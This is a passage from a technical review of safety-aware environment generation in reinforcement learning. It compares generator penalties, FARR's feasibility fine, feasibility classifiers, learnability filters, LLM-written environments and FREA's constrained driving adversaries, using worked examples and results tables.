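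*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) generates training scenarios and bounds the probability that the trained agent will violate a constraint. In tests on CartPole and a four-legged robot, it gave better guarantees than the other training methods, though one adversarial curriculum came close on CartPole. It does not use regret to choose scenarios. *TRACED*, a recent regret-based generator, adds next-state prediction error to its estimate of regret but has no term for cost.

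## Penalties in the generator's objective

A designer can also add a penalty to the generator's objective and leave the student's training objective unchanged. This penalty changes neither the student's return nor the comparator's, so a cautious student's regret on level B stays at 10. It affects only whether choosing B increases the generator's objective. A penalty in the student's reward, by contrast, changes regret because it also applies to the comparator, and a large enough one reduces the student's regret on B from 10 to 0.

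A generator-only penalty can depend on the level alone, such as one for levels with no safe policy. The student cannot affect that penalty, so the generator and student still have opposite interests in everything the student controls. If the penalty instead depends on the student's cost, the generator maximizes regret minus β times that cost. A student with the opposite objective would minimize that quantity, which it could do by causing more harm. The designer therefore has to train the student on a different objective, so the two are no longer exactly opposed and the minimax-regret theorems no longer describe the outcome.

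Penalties in the generator's objective have served purposes other than safety. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026), the generator's reward is the student's total improvement across a set of test environments, minus a weighted measure of how unevenly that improvement is spread. This reward uses progress instead of regret and has no safety cost.

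An older driving experiment used a generator-only term to restrain an overly strong adversary. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to keep or change lanes while an adversary disturbed its steering and acceleration. When the adversary's only objective was to minimize the car's reward, it tended to apply the largest disturbance available. Some driving policies became too cautious, some never recovered from early failures, and others adapted only to constant maximum disturbances. The experimenters then added a bonus for mild disturbances to the adversary's objective. Early in training, the car failed under almost any disturbance, so the adversary could earn the bonus while giving up little of its other reward. It had an incentive to use stronger disturbances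 only as the car improved.

The bonus clearly helped only when combined with a training method in which each side responds to the other's average past behaviour. That version had no collisions in a test with frequent extreme disturbances. Most of the other adversarial methods were less efficient and less safe than ordinary reinforcement learning. The experiment counted collisions separately from reward, but it had no safety budget and its adversary did not use regret.

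### Adding or subtracting the student's cost

A designer who puts the student's cost into the generator's score has to choose its sign. On the three example levels, with a reward that ignores cost, the scores are:

| Level | Regret − β × cost: cautious | Reckless | Regret + β × cost: cautious | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −β | 2 | β |
| B (trade-off) | 10 | −β | 10 | β |
| C (infeasible) | 10 − β | −2β | 10 + β | 2β |

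Adding the cost to the generator's objective makes it favor levels where the student violates the constraints. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) argues that an adversary's objective should depend directly on safety-critical events, because an adversary that only opposes the driver's reward may reduce efficiency or comfort instead of safety. The reckless student in the table has no regret on any level, so without the added term the generator would have no reason to choose dangerous levels for it.

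However, the added term makes C the generator's top choice for both students, because C has the highest cost. It also doesn't discourage the student from committing violations.

Subtracting the cost works well for the cautious student. Any positive β puts C's score below B's, so a generator that always picks the highest score never builds C. A replay method that ranks levels would still replay C ahead of A until β exceeds 8. The penalty does not change B's score because the cautious student has no cost there, so the stagnation that Beukman and colleagues describe can still occur.

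For the reckless student, every score is negative, while a level with no hazard would score 0. The generator therefore keeps this student away from hazards, although this student most needs to practise near them. Scores fall to zero well before a student is fully reckless. With β at 20, if a student crosses on B in a fraction q of episodes, the score is 10(1 − q) − 20q, which reaches zero when q is one third. If the student takes the shortcut on A with the same frequency, the score is 2(1 − q) − 20q, which reaches zero when q is one eleventh. So the generator would drop A first, even though the student could learn a safe route there that earns almost full reward.

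Subtracting the student's cost makes the generator avoid C only because the cautious student already does as little harm there as possible. The designer could instead use a penalty that depends only on the level, by subtracting β times m(θ), the lowest cost any policy can achieve there. On A, B and C, the cautious student's scores would stay at 2, 10 and 10 − β, while the reckless student's would become 0, 0 and −β. The generator would still avoid C, but it would no longer gain by keeping a reckless student away from A and B.

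### How FARR fines infeasible levels

Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARR), the method that Lanier and colleagues tested in Lava World, also uses a penalty that depends only on the level. Its generator minimizes the student's return instead of maximizing regret, and receives a penalty for any level on which no policy could achieve a high enough return.

Lanier and colleagues motivate the penalty with a cart that must balance a pole against pushes of unknown strength. A person could adjust the limit on the pushes by hand, but setting such limits would be impractical for a simulator with many parameters and layouts.

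FARR replaces these limits with a single threshold on return, τ (the paper writes λ, the usual symbol for a multiplier), which was −10 in Lava World. The feasible set is then:

F(τ) = all levels θ on which the highest R(π, θ) that any policy π can reach is at least τ

The ideal game would impose a hard constraint. The generator chooses a probability for each level, the student chooses a policy or a mixture of policies, and every level with a probability above zero must belong to F(τ):

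min over the generator's mixtures, max over the student's mixtures, of the average return, using only levels in F(τ)

Nobody knows F(τ) in advance, so FARR lets the generator choose any level but changes the payoff:

- On a feasible level, the student receives its return R(π, θ) and the generator receives −R(π, θ).
- On an infeasible level, the student receives a large constant K and the generator receives −K, whatever the student does.

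Lanier and colleagues prove that the penalty can replace the hard constraint. If the penalty K is larger than any return the student can achieve, and at least one level is feasible, the generator receives a higher payoff from any feasible level than from any infeasible one, against every possible student. An infeasible level therefore cannot appear in an equilibrium, and every equilibrium of the game with penalties is also an equilibrium of the game restricted to feasible levels.

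The proof requires the penalty to depend only on the level, so it also applies to regret. Exact regret against the best policy is never negative, so a generator rewarded with regret on feasible levels and −K on infeasible ones would avoid the infeasible ones for any K above zero. If the designer instead subtracted K from the regret on infeasible levels, K would have to exceed the largest regret on any of those levels, which is 10, on level C.

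### The three cabinets

Lanier and colleagues illustrate the fine with a small game. The generator hides a bowl in a left, middle or locked right cabinet. The middle one is harder to reach than the left, and nobody can open the right one. The student cannot see where the bowl is and must decide whether to try to grab it, with a penalty for a failed attempt. The threshold is 1 and the fine is 500. The returns below are illustrative:

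| Bowl's position | Student grabs | Student doesn't try | Best return | Either choice, with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 0 | 2 | unchanged |
| Middle | 1 | 0 | 1 | unchanged |
| Right (locked) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Without the penalty, a return-minimizing generator puts the bowl in the locked cabinet often enough to make grabbing pointless, and the student never tries. A penalty of 500 for using the locked cabinet leads the generator to put the bowl in the middle cabinet instead, where the student always grabs it and gets a reward of 1. Always grabbing is the right behaviour if the real bowl is always in a cabinet that opens.

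Regret alone doesn't achieve this. Grabbing has a regret of 1 on the locked cabinet, and not trying has a regret of 2 on the left one. The minimax-regret student grabs in two thirds of episodes, so its expected regret is 2/3 on both. The generator chooses the locked cabinet two thirds of the time. If the generator's reward were −500 for the locked cabinet and regret for the others, a student that always grabbed would have no regret on any level the generator could choose without incurring the penalty.

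The penalty also has to be large enough. A penalty of 0.5 would lower the generator's score by less than the 1 it loses when the student takes the bowl from the middle cabinet, so the generator would go back to the locked one.

### The training loop

FARR finds the equilibrium with an adapted version of policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the procedure that Lanier and colleagues also used for the other generators in Lava World. It keeps a table with the payoff of every stored student policy on every stored level. Each round has four steps:

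1. The algorithm solves the table as an ordinary matrix game, which gives a mixture of policies for the student and a mixture of levels for the generator. This takes a second or less.
2. It trains a new student policy by reinforcement learning against the generator's current mixture.
3. It draws three new levels at random. For each one, it trains a separate policy, the evaluator, on that level alone and treats the evaluator's return as the best achievable. If the return is below τ, the level incurs the fine.
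4. It runs the new pairings of policies and levels to fill in the missing payoffs, with 100 episodes per pairing in the robot tasks.

The final student is a mixture that draws one of its stored policies at the start of each episode. The student policies train on the ordinary reward because their actions cannot change the penalty. The penalty appears only in the payoff table, which the algorithm uses to compute the mixtures.

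The generator in this loop can only reweight levels that random search has found, not learn to design its own, which Lanier and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Random search may be enough when a level has two parameters, as in the robot tests, but it would rarely find the right arrangement of walls in a maze.

### Results on three robots

Lanier and colleagues, who presented FARR at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022, tested it on the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. The generator set two parameters of the distribution of pushes on the robot's torso, controlling their typical strength and direction. The researchers compared FARR with return minimization, regret and domain randomization. All four used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm for the student, and all but domain randomization used the PSRO loop.

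To know which levels were feasible, they laid a grid of 121 settings over the two parameters and trained seven policies on each, or 847 per robot. They then measured each student's lowest average return on any feasible setting. FARR did well at all nine thresholds, and other methods matched it at two:

| Robot | Lowest threshold | Middle threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −1,000: FARR best | 0: FARR best | 1,000: regret also robust |
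| Hopper | 200: FARR best | 400: FARR best | 600: regret and domain randomization also robust |
| Walker2D | 200: FARR best | 400: FARR best | 600: FARR best |

Regret and domain randomization don't use the threshold τ, so raising it didn't change their training levels. Raising τ removed the harsher pushes from the test, which is probably why the students trained with those methods caught up. FARR's generator produced both levels well inside the feasible set and levels at its edge, where the pushes were as hard as the threshold allowed.

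These experiments combined a student, an adaptive generator and a feasibility test, but had no separate cost or budget. They show that a penalty can keep a generator away from levels where high return is impossible, but they don't test whether it does the same for levels where safety is impossible.

### Choosing the threshold and the fine

Lanier and colleagues recommend setting τ to the lowest return that an ideal policy would earn on any level the student will meet in use. A higher threshold removes levels the student should prepare for. In the cabinet game, a τ of 1.5 would rule out the middle cabinet. A threshold that is too low allows impossible levels. With τ at 0, the locked cabinet passes because a student that doesn't try earns 0. If τ is so high that no level passes, every level gets the same penalty and the generator's objective doesn't favor one over another.

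A return threshold can't identify unsafe levels when the reward doesn't include cost. The best return is 10 on A, B and C, so any τ either admits all three or excludes all three. With a penalty of 20 per unit of cost, the best returns become 8, 0 and −20. A threshold of −10 then removes only C, while a threshold of 5 removes B as well. But a large enough reward can offset the penalty for a violation. On a version of C where the goal reward is 50, crossing earns 50 − 40 = 10, so the level passes either threshold even though no policy there is safe.

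The size of the penalty is easier to choose, since any value above the highest achievable return satisfies the theorem. Lanier and colleagues used 50 in Lava World and 1,000,000 for the robots. A penalty that large causes little trouble in a payoff table, but if the generator learns from its own rewards, as PAIRED's does, it could obscure the differences between feasible levels. A smaller penalty may not be enough. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024) report in *FREA* that a driving-scenario generator with a fixed penalty still produced many situations the car could not safely escape.

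### One trained policy for every level

FARR uses most of its compute to train evaluators. In the robot experiments, each policy trained for 6 or 7 million steps, and each round needs one student policy and three evaluators. A round therefore takes 24 to 28 million steps, three quarters of which are used only to judge levels. Each robot experiment ran for about 72 hours.

Cutting the evaluator's training saves computation but makes some feasible levels look infeasible. Reaching τ is good evidence that a level is feasible, but an evaluator that falls short may only need more training. Similarly, So and colleagues point out that in a deterministic environment, one safe run proves that a level is feasible, but an unsafe run may only reflect a poor policy.

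The penalty makes these mistakes harmful. If the threshold is 600 and the evaluator reaches 590, the level incurs the full penalty, just as it would if the evaluator had scored zero. The generator then avoids the level, and the student gets no practice on it. The mistake is most likely on hard levels that are only just feasible, which are the ones a generator like FARR's should find. FARR did poorly in So and colleagues' comparison, which trained each policy for 50,000 steps, less than a hundredth of the number Lanier and colleagues used for their robots. The tasks were different, but the short training may explain part of the result.

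The payoff runs offer a partial remedy. They test every stored student policy on every level, so a designer could remove the penalty whenever any of those policies reaches τ. Lanier and colleagues don't describe such a check. It would need enough episodes per pairing that a lucky average doesn't make an impossible level look feasible.

### Replacing the return threshold with a cost budget

FARR has no cost signal, so how it would work with a safety budget is a matter of inference. The natural change is to test whether m(θ), the lowest achievable cost, is within the budget d:

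generator's score = regret(π, θ) if m(θ) ≤ d, and −K otherwise

With a budget of 0, A and B pass and C incurs the fine. The test doesn't include reward, so a large reward can't mask a violation. The theorem's argument still applies because the fine depends only on the level. If regret uses a safe comparator, a reckless student's regret can be as low as −10 on B, so the fine K must exceed 10 to keep C ranked last.

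The evaluator would have to minimize cost instead of maximizing return. Minimizing cost could be easier where standing still is safe, but not for a robot that has to keep its balance. The designer also can't learn from an evaluator trained only on cost how much return a safe policy could earn, so calculating regret against a safe comparator would require a second policy for each level, trained to maximize return within the budget.

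Randomness makes a strict budget hard to check. If an evaluator completes 100 episodes without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That is enough to accept a level under a budget of 0.05 violations per episode, but not to show that a budget of 0 is achievable.

The generator's penalty would also keep levels that trade reward against safety. B passes the cost test, and a cautious student's regret there remains 10 if the comparator may ignore the limit. A designer could add a second threshold on the best safe return, but that return is 0 on B, so any positive threshold would remove B and the practice it offers in giving up reward to stay safe. The generator's penalty also would not restrain the student, which would still need its own constraint or a penalty on cost to stop it from crossing on B.

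## Filtering out levels that no policy can make safe

A penalty makes the generator less likely to choose infeasible levels, while a feasibility filter removes them from its choices. Both require judging whether any policy could stay safe on a level. FARR spends most of its computation on this because it trains a new policy for every level it considers. Using the student's own training runs as evidence takes less computation, but they can reliably show only that a level is feasible, not that it is infeasible.

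### Safe runs and failed runs

In a deterministic environment, the same actions on the same level always lead to the same result. If the student finishes even one episode without a violation, the level is feasible, because a policy that repeats those actions will also be safe. This holds even if the student later forgets how to handle the level. A violation doesn't show that the level is infeasible, because the student may be too weak to find the safe behaviour.

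Repeated crashes are only slightly better evidence that no policy can make a level safe. So and colleagues analyse a toy problem in which the student fails if it makes a single wrong choice in a chain. With nine choices between two actions, a student that picks at random is safe in 1 run out of 512. It has an 82% chance of failing a hundred times in a row, even though a safe policy exists.

A safe run also proves safety only for as long as it lasts. Although So and colleagues define safety as avoiding unsafe states forever, they cut episodes off after at most 1,000 steps in their main tasks. A robot that would have fallen at step 1,001 therefore counts as safe.

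### Two kinds of error

A filter can admit an infeasible level or reject a feasible one. The harm from admitting an infeasible level depends on the training objective. In worst-case training, a single infeasible level gives every policy the same worst result, as in the snowstorm example. If the student instead trains for the average result over 100 levels, one infeasible level wastes a hundredth of its practice and does little other damage.

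If the filter rejects a feasible level, the student doesn't practise on it and may later crash in conditions that a better-trained policy could have handled. This error also tends to sustain itself, because a weak student fails on many levels, the filter rejects them, and without practice the student never produces the safe run that would show they are feasible.

A stricter filter lets through fewer infeasible levels but rejects more feasible ones. Feasibility-Guided Exploration (So et al.) handles these two errors separately. It trains for the worst case only on levels with good evidence of feasibility, and it uses most of the remaining training on levels it has provisionally rejected.

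### Searching for the largest safe set

The method looks for a set of levels and a policy at the same time:

find the largest set of levels Θ′ such that one policy is safe on every level in Θ′

Asking for the largest set rules out trivial answers, such as a set that contains only flat, empty roads. So and colleagues illustrate the problem with one car following another. The level parameters θ are the following car's maximum acceleration, which depends on the weather, and its initial speed relative to the car in front. For some combinations of slippery road and high relative speed, no policy can prevent a crash. The method has to find the boundary of those combinations and learn to drive safely right up to it.

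The algorithm keeps a list of every level on which the student has ever finished a safe episode, which we can call the proven set. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The student plays levels from three sources, described below, and updates its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. The algorithm adds any newly safe levels to the proven set.
3. It trains a feasibility classifier, a neural network that takes θ and estimates whether some policy could be safe there.
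4. It trains a second classifier to predict whether the current student would be safe on a given level.
5. It picks the proven level on which the second classifier predicts the worst result and adds it to a rehearsal store.

The fifth step is a form of regret maximization, as So and colleagues point out. The best achievable return on a proven level is known to be 0, the return of a safe episode, so the student's regret is highest on the level where it does worst.

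### How the classifier handles unreliable failures

A classifier normally learns from examples of both classes, but here no levels are known for certain to be infeasible. To work around this, So and colleagues mix two sources of training data. A share α of the examples comes from the proven set, where every label is "safe" and correct. The rest come from the student's latest runs and are labeled by whether the student stayed safe, so some of the "unsafe" labels are wrong.

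With enough data, the classifier's score for a level approaches

score = [α × F × V + (1 − α) × S × N] / [α × V + (1 − α) × N]

F is 1 if the level is feasible and 0 if it isn't. S is the probability that the current student is safe on that level. V and N are the level's densities in the two sources, the proven set and the latest runs respectively.

Suppose the student once handled a level safely but now always fails there. If α is 0.8 and the two densities are equal, the score is (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. The student's failures lower the score from 1, but the earlier safe attempt keeps it well above 0.5, the threshold So and colleagues use. On an infeasible level, F and S are both 0, so the score is 0 for any α.

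The score is also 0 on a feasible level that the student has never solved, because V and S are both 0 there. The classifier retains information about past successes, but it can't identify a level that only a better student could solve.

The experiments used an α of 0.5, which gives the forgotten level a score of 0.5, just enough to pass. If the latest runs covered that level twice as densely as the proven set did, the score would drop to 1/3. The classifier would then reject the level unless the student was safe on it at least a quarter of the time.

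This kind of mistake tends to correct itself. So and colleagues analyze the case where the second source contains only levels that the classifier labels infeasible. As a proven level's score rises, the level appears less often in that source, so fewer failures pull the score down. Their result implies that if α is 0.5, levels are spread evenly, and the proven set covers at most half of the space, then the scores of all proven levels rise to 1, even for a student that fails everywhere. In the actual algorithm, the second source also contains other levels, so the result applies only approximately.

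In theory, the formula ensures that the classifier never accepts an infeasible level. But a real network estimates an unfamiliar level's score from similar levels, so it may accept an infeasible level that is close to many feasible ones in θ.

### Where the practice levels come from

The student's levels come from three distributions, in fixed proportions:

- 2% come from the base distribution, the designer's original spread of levels.
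- 88% come from the exploration distribution, which draws levels from the base distribution and keeps only those that the feasibility classifier rejects.
- 10% come from the rehearsal store, which holds the worst proven levels from all earlier rounds.

The student practices a lot on levels that the classifier considers infeasible, because these include all the feasible levels that the student has yet to solve. Playing the rejected levels is the only way to find the feasible ones. The truly infeasible levels waste time, but they don't dominate the objective because exploration trains the student for the average result.

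Exploration can waste most of its practice on infeasible levels. In ToyLevels, the simplest of the test tasks, an agent falls through a map and has to steer around obstacles. Under the base distribution, it starts in an easy region 90% of the time, in an infeasible one 9.99% of the time and in a hard but feasible one 0.01% of the time. Once the classifier has accepted the easy region, exploration draws from the other two. Only 1 exploration level in 1,000 is then hard but feasible, and almost all the rest are infeasible. The hard region's share of all practice rises from 0.01% to about 0.09%.

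Rehearsal addresses forgetting. A student that trains only on its current worst level can improve there but lose its skill on another level, which then becomes the worst, and the cycle can repeat. In a simple example from So and colleagues, two players each pick a number, and one wants the product high while the other wants it low. If both adjust their numbers by gradient steps, they never settle. When one player responds to the whole history of the other's choices, as the student does through the rehearsal store, play converges. The proof assumes conditions that neural networks don't meet, so convergence in the real tasks remains an open question.

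### Results on the avoidance tasks

So and colleagues tested the method on ToyLevels, on the driving and hopping tasks described earlier, and on several others. In one, a simulated cheetah had to keep its head between two boundaries while the platform under it moved up and down, which sometimes required standing on its hind legs. In another, an aircraft had to follow a second one, staying 500 to 1,000 feet away and within a narrow range of angles. A lunar lander had to reach its platform using only camera images and a fuel reading, in levels defined by either two or nine parameters.

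The baselines were domain randomization, PLR, PAIRED, FARR, ACCEL, Sampling for Learnability, a return-minimizing generator and VDS, which picks levels where several value estimates disagree. All used the same reward and learning algorithm, and differed in how they chose levels. On the lander tasks, the only baselines were domain randomization, PLR and VDS.

Nobody knows exactly which levels in these tasks are feasible, so the experimenters counted a level as feasible if any method made it safe in any training run. They then measured each method's safety rate on those levels. This test set has the same bias as the proven set because it leaves out any feasible level that every method failed.

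By this measure, Feasibility-Guided Exploration was safe on nearly all feasible levels in the five main tasks. Its advantage was greatest on levels that domain randomization had never solved in any run, where it covered over 50% more than the best competing method. Outside ToyLevels, when only one method could make a level safe, that method was nearly always Feasibility-Guided Exploration.

The hopping task shows how the filter redirects practice. Early on, the robot learned to stay safe on flat ground, and the classifier marked that region as feasible. Exploration then stopped drawing levels from that region and drew them from unsolved ones instead. Once the robot had solved those, only the gap between the platforms remained, which is why so much practice took place there.

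Removing parts of the method gave an idea of what each contributes:

- Without exploration, the student solved far fewer of the driving levels that domain randomization could not.
- Without rehearsal, it lost less on those hard levels but more on easier ones, and training on ToyLevels became unstable.
- Two alternatives to the classifier estimated how densely the proven set covered each level. Both did worse on the driving task, although the better one still beat PLR.
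- Changing α made a moderate difference. A value of 0.75 worked best on the driving task, and every value tested there beat PLR.

When So and colleagues gave students trained with domain randomization a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, coverage of hard levels improved only slightly. This more conventional way to encourage exploration did not replace the method.

These experiments included a student, an adaptive choice of levels and a feasibility filter, but only the small test on ToyLevels added a goal that competed with safety, which was to save control effort. With both safe-learning algorithms in that test, students trained on levels from Feasibility-Guided Exploration combined low effort and wide safety better than students trained on levels from domain randomization. The method still chose levels by safety alone, so the test does not show what a generator would do if its regret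 included the competing goal.

### Where one safe run is not enough

The method of So and colleagues depends heavily on their assumption that dynamics are deterministic. In the earlier rockfall example, the agent is wrecked in half of all episodes, so the chance of at least one safe run in ten attempts is 99.9%. One safe run puts the level in the proven set permanently, because the algorithm has no step for removing levels. The rehearsal store would then fill with such levels, since the student keeps failing on them. For future work, So and colleagues suggest constraining the probability of failure, but this would require many runs for each level.

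The student also sees the level parameters, so it can behave differently on each level. Without them, the proven set might contain levels that are feasible alone but not together, such as the two with a hidden hazard on opposite sides. A student that guesses would eventually be safe on each, and the method would then search for a single policy that is always safe on both, even though none exists.

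When the budget is above zero, one episode within budget doesn't prove that a stochastic policy's expected cost is within budget. The designer would have to test the policy repeatedly or make it deterministic first.

### Learnability as a filter

Rutherford and colleagues' Sampling for Learnability has no feasibility classifier, but its score of p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate, has a similar effect. In their robot-navigation task, the method regularly draws 5,000 random levels, runs the student on each and keeps the 100 with the highest scores for training. An impossible level is never kept because the student never succeeds on it, which gives it a score of 0.

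The reasoning behind the formula is that p measures how often the student gets a successful run to learn from, and 1 − p measures how much room it has to improve. Rutherford and colleagues restrict the formula to deterministic tasks that end in either success or failure.

To measure how much of the benefit comes from filtering alone, they also tested a variant that gave the same score to every level the student solved sometimes but not always. It beat the earlier regret-based methods on both tasks where they tried it, but by a smaller margin than p(1 − p) did. Dropping levels the student never or always solved therefore accounts for part of the improvement, and ranking the remaining levels accounts for the rest.

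For a constrained student, a designer could redefine p as the share of runs that succeed without a violation. C then always scores 0. If a student takes the safe route on A in half its runs, A scores 0.25, the highest possible score. But a reckless student never succeeds safely on any of the three levels, so they all score 0. The filter would discard A just when this student most needs to learn the safe route. Unlike Feasibility-Guided Exploration, the method doesn't deliberately return to rejected levels.

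Using few runs makes this worse. If the student succeeds safely on a level 5% of the time, ten runs will include no safe success in 60% of cases, and the level will look infeasible.

With several agents, the filter can also let infeasible levels through, because Rutherford and colleagues add up p(1 − p) over all agents on a level. If four robots share a level and one can't avoid a crash, the other three can still bring the score to 0.75 out of a possible 1. The researchers saw a harmless version of this in their experiments, where one robot could not reach its goal on some selected levels but the others could still learn.

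A recent benchmark already uses a version of p that includes safety. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compared fourteen ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. A run counts as a success only if the robot travels a set distance without ever falling. Two of the methods used learnability. One drew new terrain from the full range of difficulty, and the other began with easy terrain and edited it. The results below are average success rates for two of the robots, the Unitree Go1 and Google's Barkour:

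| Method | Go1: random terrain | Go1: unfamiliar types | Barkour: random terrain | Barkour: unfamiliar types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnability, full range | 45% | 41% | 31% | 45% |
| Learnability, easy start | 57% | 41% | 60% | 37% |
| Domain randomization | 35% | 30% | 21% | 22% |
| PAIRED | 29% | 37% | 23% | 27% |

The random terrain in this test was at only a quarter of full difficulty. The easy start probably did better there because it supplies more terrain the robot can sometimes cross. At full difficulty, even the best of the fourteen methods succeeded on only 19% of levels with Go1 and at most 5% with Barkour, so learnability would be 0 on most levels drawn from the full range. But on types of terrain that no method had trained on, the full-range version had the highest score on Barkour, so the filter evidently left it enough hard levels to learn something useful.

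These experiments trained a student on adaptively chosen levels and counted an attempt as successful only if the robot did not fall. They had no separate safety cost or budget, so standing still and falling counted equally as failures.

### Generators that write environments as code

Language models can now write whole environments as programs, which allows a much wider range of levels, including many impossible ones. *COvolve* needs a filter because its generator looks for environments that minimize the return of the current mixture of policies, and an unsolvable environment would do that perfectly. The paper acknowledges that environments generated without constraints can be infeasible, and describes different safeguards for each of its three domains.

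In the maze domain, the program searches each layout for a route from start to goal, taking account of locked doors and their keys. If there is no route, the program tries another layout, up to 1,000 times. The instructions forbid the language model from changing the functions that carry out this check. In the 2D navigation domain, the program divides the map into a grid, enlarges every obstacle by the agent's radius, and checks whether the agent can reach the goal through the remaining space.

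These searches don't depend on the student's skill, so they avoid the problem of unreliable failures. If a complete search of a maze finds no route, there is none. The grid version is less exact because a coarse grid could miss a narrow passage.

A designer could turn a route search into a safety filter by treating hazards as walls. This would work reliably in a maze where nothing else moves. But a car may have a clear route and still have too little time to brake, which is why driving generators use reachability filters.

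For its driving domain, *COvolve* relies largely on prompting the language model to keep at least one workable driving strategy available, avoid oversized vehicles and not let any other road user force a collision. The prompt also requires the model to leave in place an existing guard against pedestrians hitting the side of the car. The paper describes no search to confirm that a safe strategy exists. Collisions and red-light violations end an episode as failures, so an unavoidable collision would help the generator reach its objective. These experiments had a return-minimizing generator and feasibility checks, but no regret objective or cost budget.

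Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, check even less in advance. Their system, DiCode, has a language model write new versions of Craftax, a survival game with crafting and combat. Before training on a level, the system briefly runs the agent in it to catch code that crashes or doesn't compile. After that, it relies on learnability. It replays levels according to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, and creates new levels only from those the agent solves at least half the time. An impossible level can therefore take up some training time, but the system won't base new levels on it.

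Mitsides and colleagues found another reason why failures are hard to interpret. The game gives many small rewards for things like eating and gathering, so an agent could collect those and ignore the goal of a generated level. The language model then couldn't distinguish a level that was too hard from one that the agent wasn't attempting. They solved this by adding a bonus for completing the goal, worth at least twice the agent's expected return in the normal game. For a student under a safety limit, the bonus would have to depend on completing the goal safely, or it would reward crossing the hazard on B and C.

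DiCode identifies randomness as a weakness of the learnability score, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. If luck decides a level and the agent wins half the time, the score stays at its maximum of 0.25 and the system keeps choosing that level. DiCode proposes also measuring whether the success rate is changing. That would remove the rockfall level from training, because the student's success rate there never improves. DiCode's experiments had a student and an adaptive generator, but no cost signal or safety limit.

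### Trade-off levels pass the filter

Level B passes any filter that checks only whether a safe policy exists, just as it avoids a penalty on infeasible levels. After a perfect filter removes C, a generator whose comparator may ignore the limit chooses B every time for a cautious student, so the student gets no more useful practice than before.

A stricter filter could require that the student be able to reach the goal safely. This would remove B but still admit less extreme trade-off levels. Suppose the detour on level A were so long that the safe route earned 1 instead of 8. The level would pass the filter, but a student that took the safe route would have a regret of 9.

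The proven set could supply a better comparator. For each level, the algorithm could store the highest return that any safe run has achieved, and the generator could measure regret against that return. The student that takes the long detour would then have no regret. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the stored return would be too low on any level where the student has not yet found the best safe route. If the student has only ever stayed put on A, for example, the best recorded safe return is 0. Measured regret would also be 0, so it would not lead the generator to send the student back to discover the safe route.

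## Constraining a driving-scenario generator step by step

Some driving-scenario generators have a safety constraint of their own, which limits how dangerous they may make a situation. They maximize risk or collisions for a given driving system, not regret. The driving system usually stays fixed while the generator learns and has no cost budget. Experiments with these generators are relevant here because they test that limit, which the regret-based methods lack.

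The filters in the previous section evaluate whole levels. A driving generator steers other vehicles during the episode, so it can turn a safe situation into an unsolvable one at any moment. Researchers have therefore applied the limit at every step.

### Learning where escape is still possible

Chen and colleagues built FREA in the driving simulator CARLA. Its generator controls a few vehicles near the tested car. Each of these attackers earns reward for approaching a point on the car's planned route, gets a bonus of 15 for coming within 2 metres of that point, and loses 15 if it hits other traffic. With this reward alone, an attacker can cut in so sharply that no driver could avoid the crash.

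FREA therefore starts by learning the car's largest feasible region, which is the set of states from which some way of driving still avoids a collision. The method comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that works out which states a system can reach or avoid. Let h be 18 when another vehicle is within 0.1 metres of the car, and −1 otherwise. The value of a state s is then

V(s) = min over driving policies, max over future times t, of h(sₜ)

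If some policy can keep the car clear of everything, the highest h it reaches is −1, so V is negative and the state is feasible. If every policy ends in contact, V is 18 and the state is infeasible.

Chen and colleagues learned V offline from 300,000 recorded interactions, because interaction with a single fixed driver would reveal only the escapes that driver finds. Two drivers supplied 100,000 interactions each in ordinary traffic, and one of them supplied another 100,000 while facing an unconstrained attacker. The network fits V mainly to the safest actions in these data, because an action that turns out safer than the current estimate counts nine times as much as one that turns out more dangerous.

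The generator then trains on one of two objectives at each step. If the car's current and next states are both feasible, the generator trains to choose actions that increase the attack reward. If either state is infeasible, it trains only to restore the car's chance of escape.

### A switch compared with a price

Chen and colleagues compared FREA with two generators that share its attack reward. The first, called PPO after the learning algorithm it uses, has no constraint. The second, FPPO-RS, subtracts a penalty whenever the car is in an infeasible state. Chen and colleagues call the penalty fixed, but it grows with V up to a maximum of 1 per step. An attacker could keep the car in an infeasible state for ten steps, lose at most 10, and still have a net gain if this earned it the bonus of 15.

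The same skilled driver faced all three generators at intersections in two simulated towns:

| Generator | Town05: collision rate | Infeasible share | Infeasible distance | Town02: collision rate | Infeasible share | Infeasible distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 37.5% | 35.6% | 10.6 m | 30.0% | 51.2% | 12.4 m |
| FPPO-RS | 11.3% | 34.9% | 9.1 m | 24.3% | 45.4% | 9.2 m |
| FREA | 5.0% | 31.1% | 6.3 m | 5.7% | 27.2% | 4.9 m |

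The infeasible share is the proportion of states from which the car could no longer escape, counting only runs that ended in a collision. The infeasible distance is how far away the attacker was when escape first became impossible. A larger distance means the crash became unavoidable earlier.

The penalty cut collisions sharply in Town05 but only modestly in Town02, and it barely changed the infeasible share in Town05. FREA's switch did better on every measure and kept many of the near misses that make such scenarios useful. Chen and colleagues plotted how soon the vehicles would have collided at their current speeds and how closely in time they crossed the same point. PPO produced the most near misses. FREA and FPPO-RS produced similar numbers, both higher than in ordinary traffic. The paper shows these results as distributions, without counts.

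Both infeasibility measures rely on the same learned V that guided FREA's training, so they could favour FREA. The collision rate doesn't depend on V and gives the same ranking.

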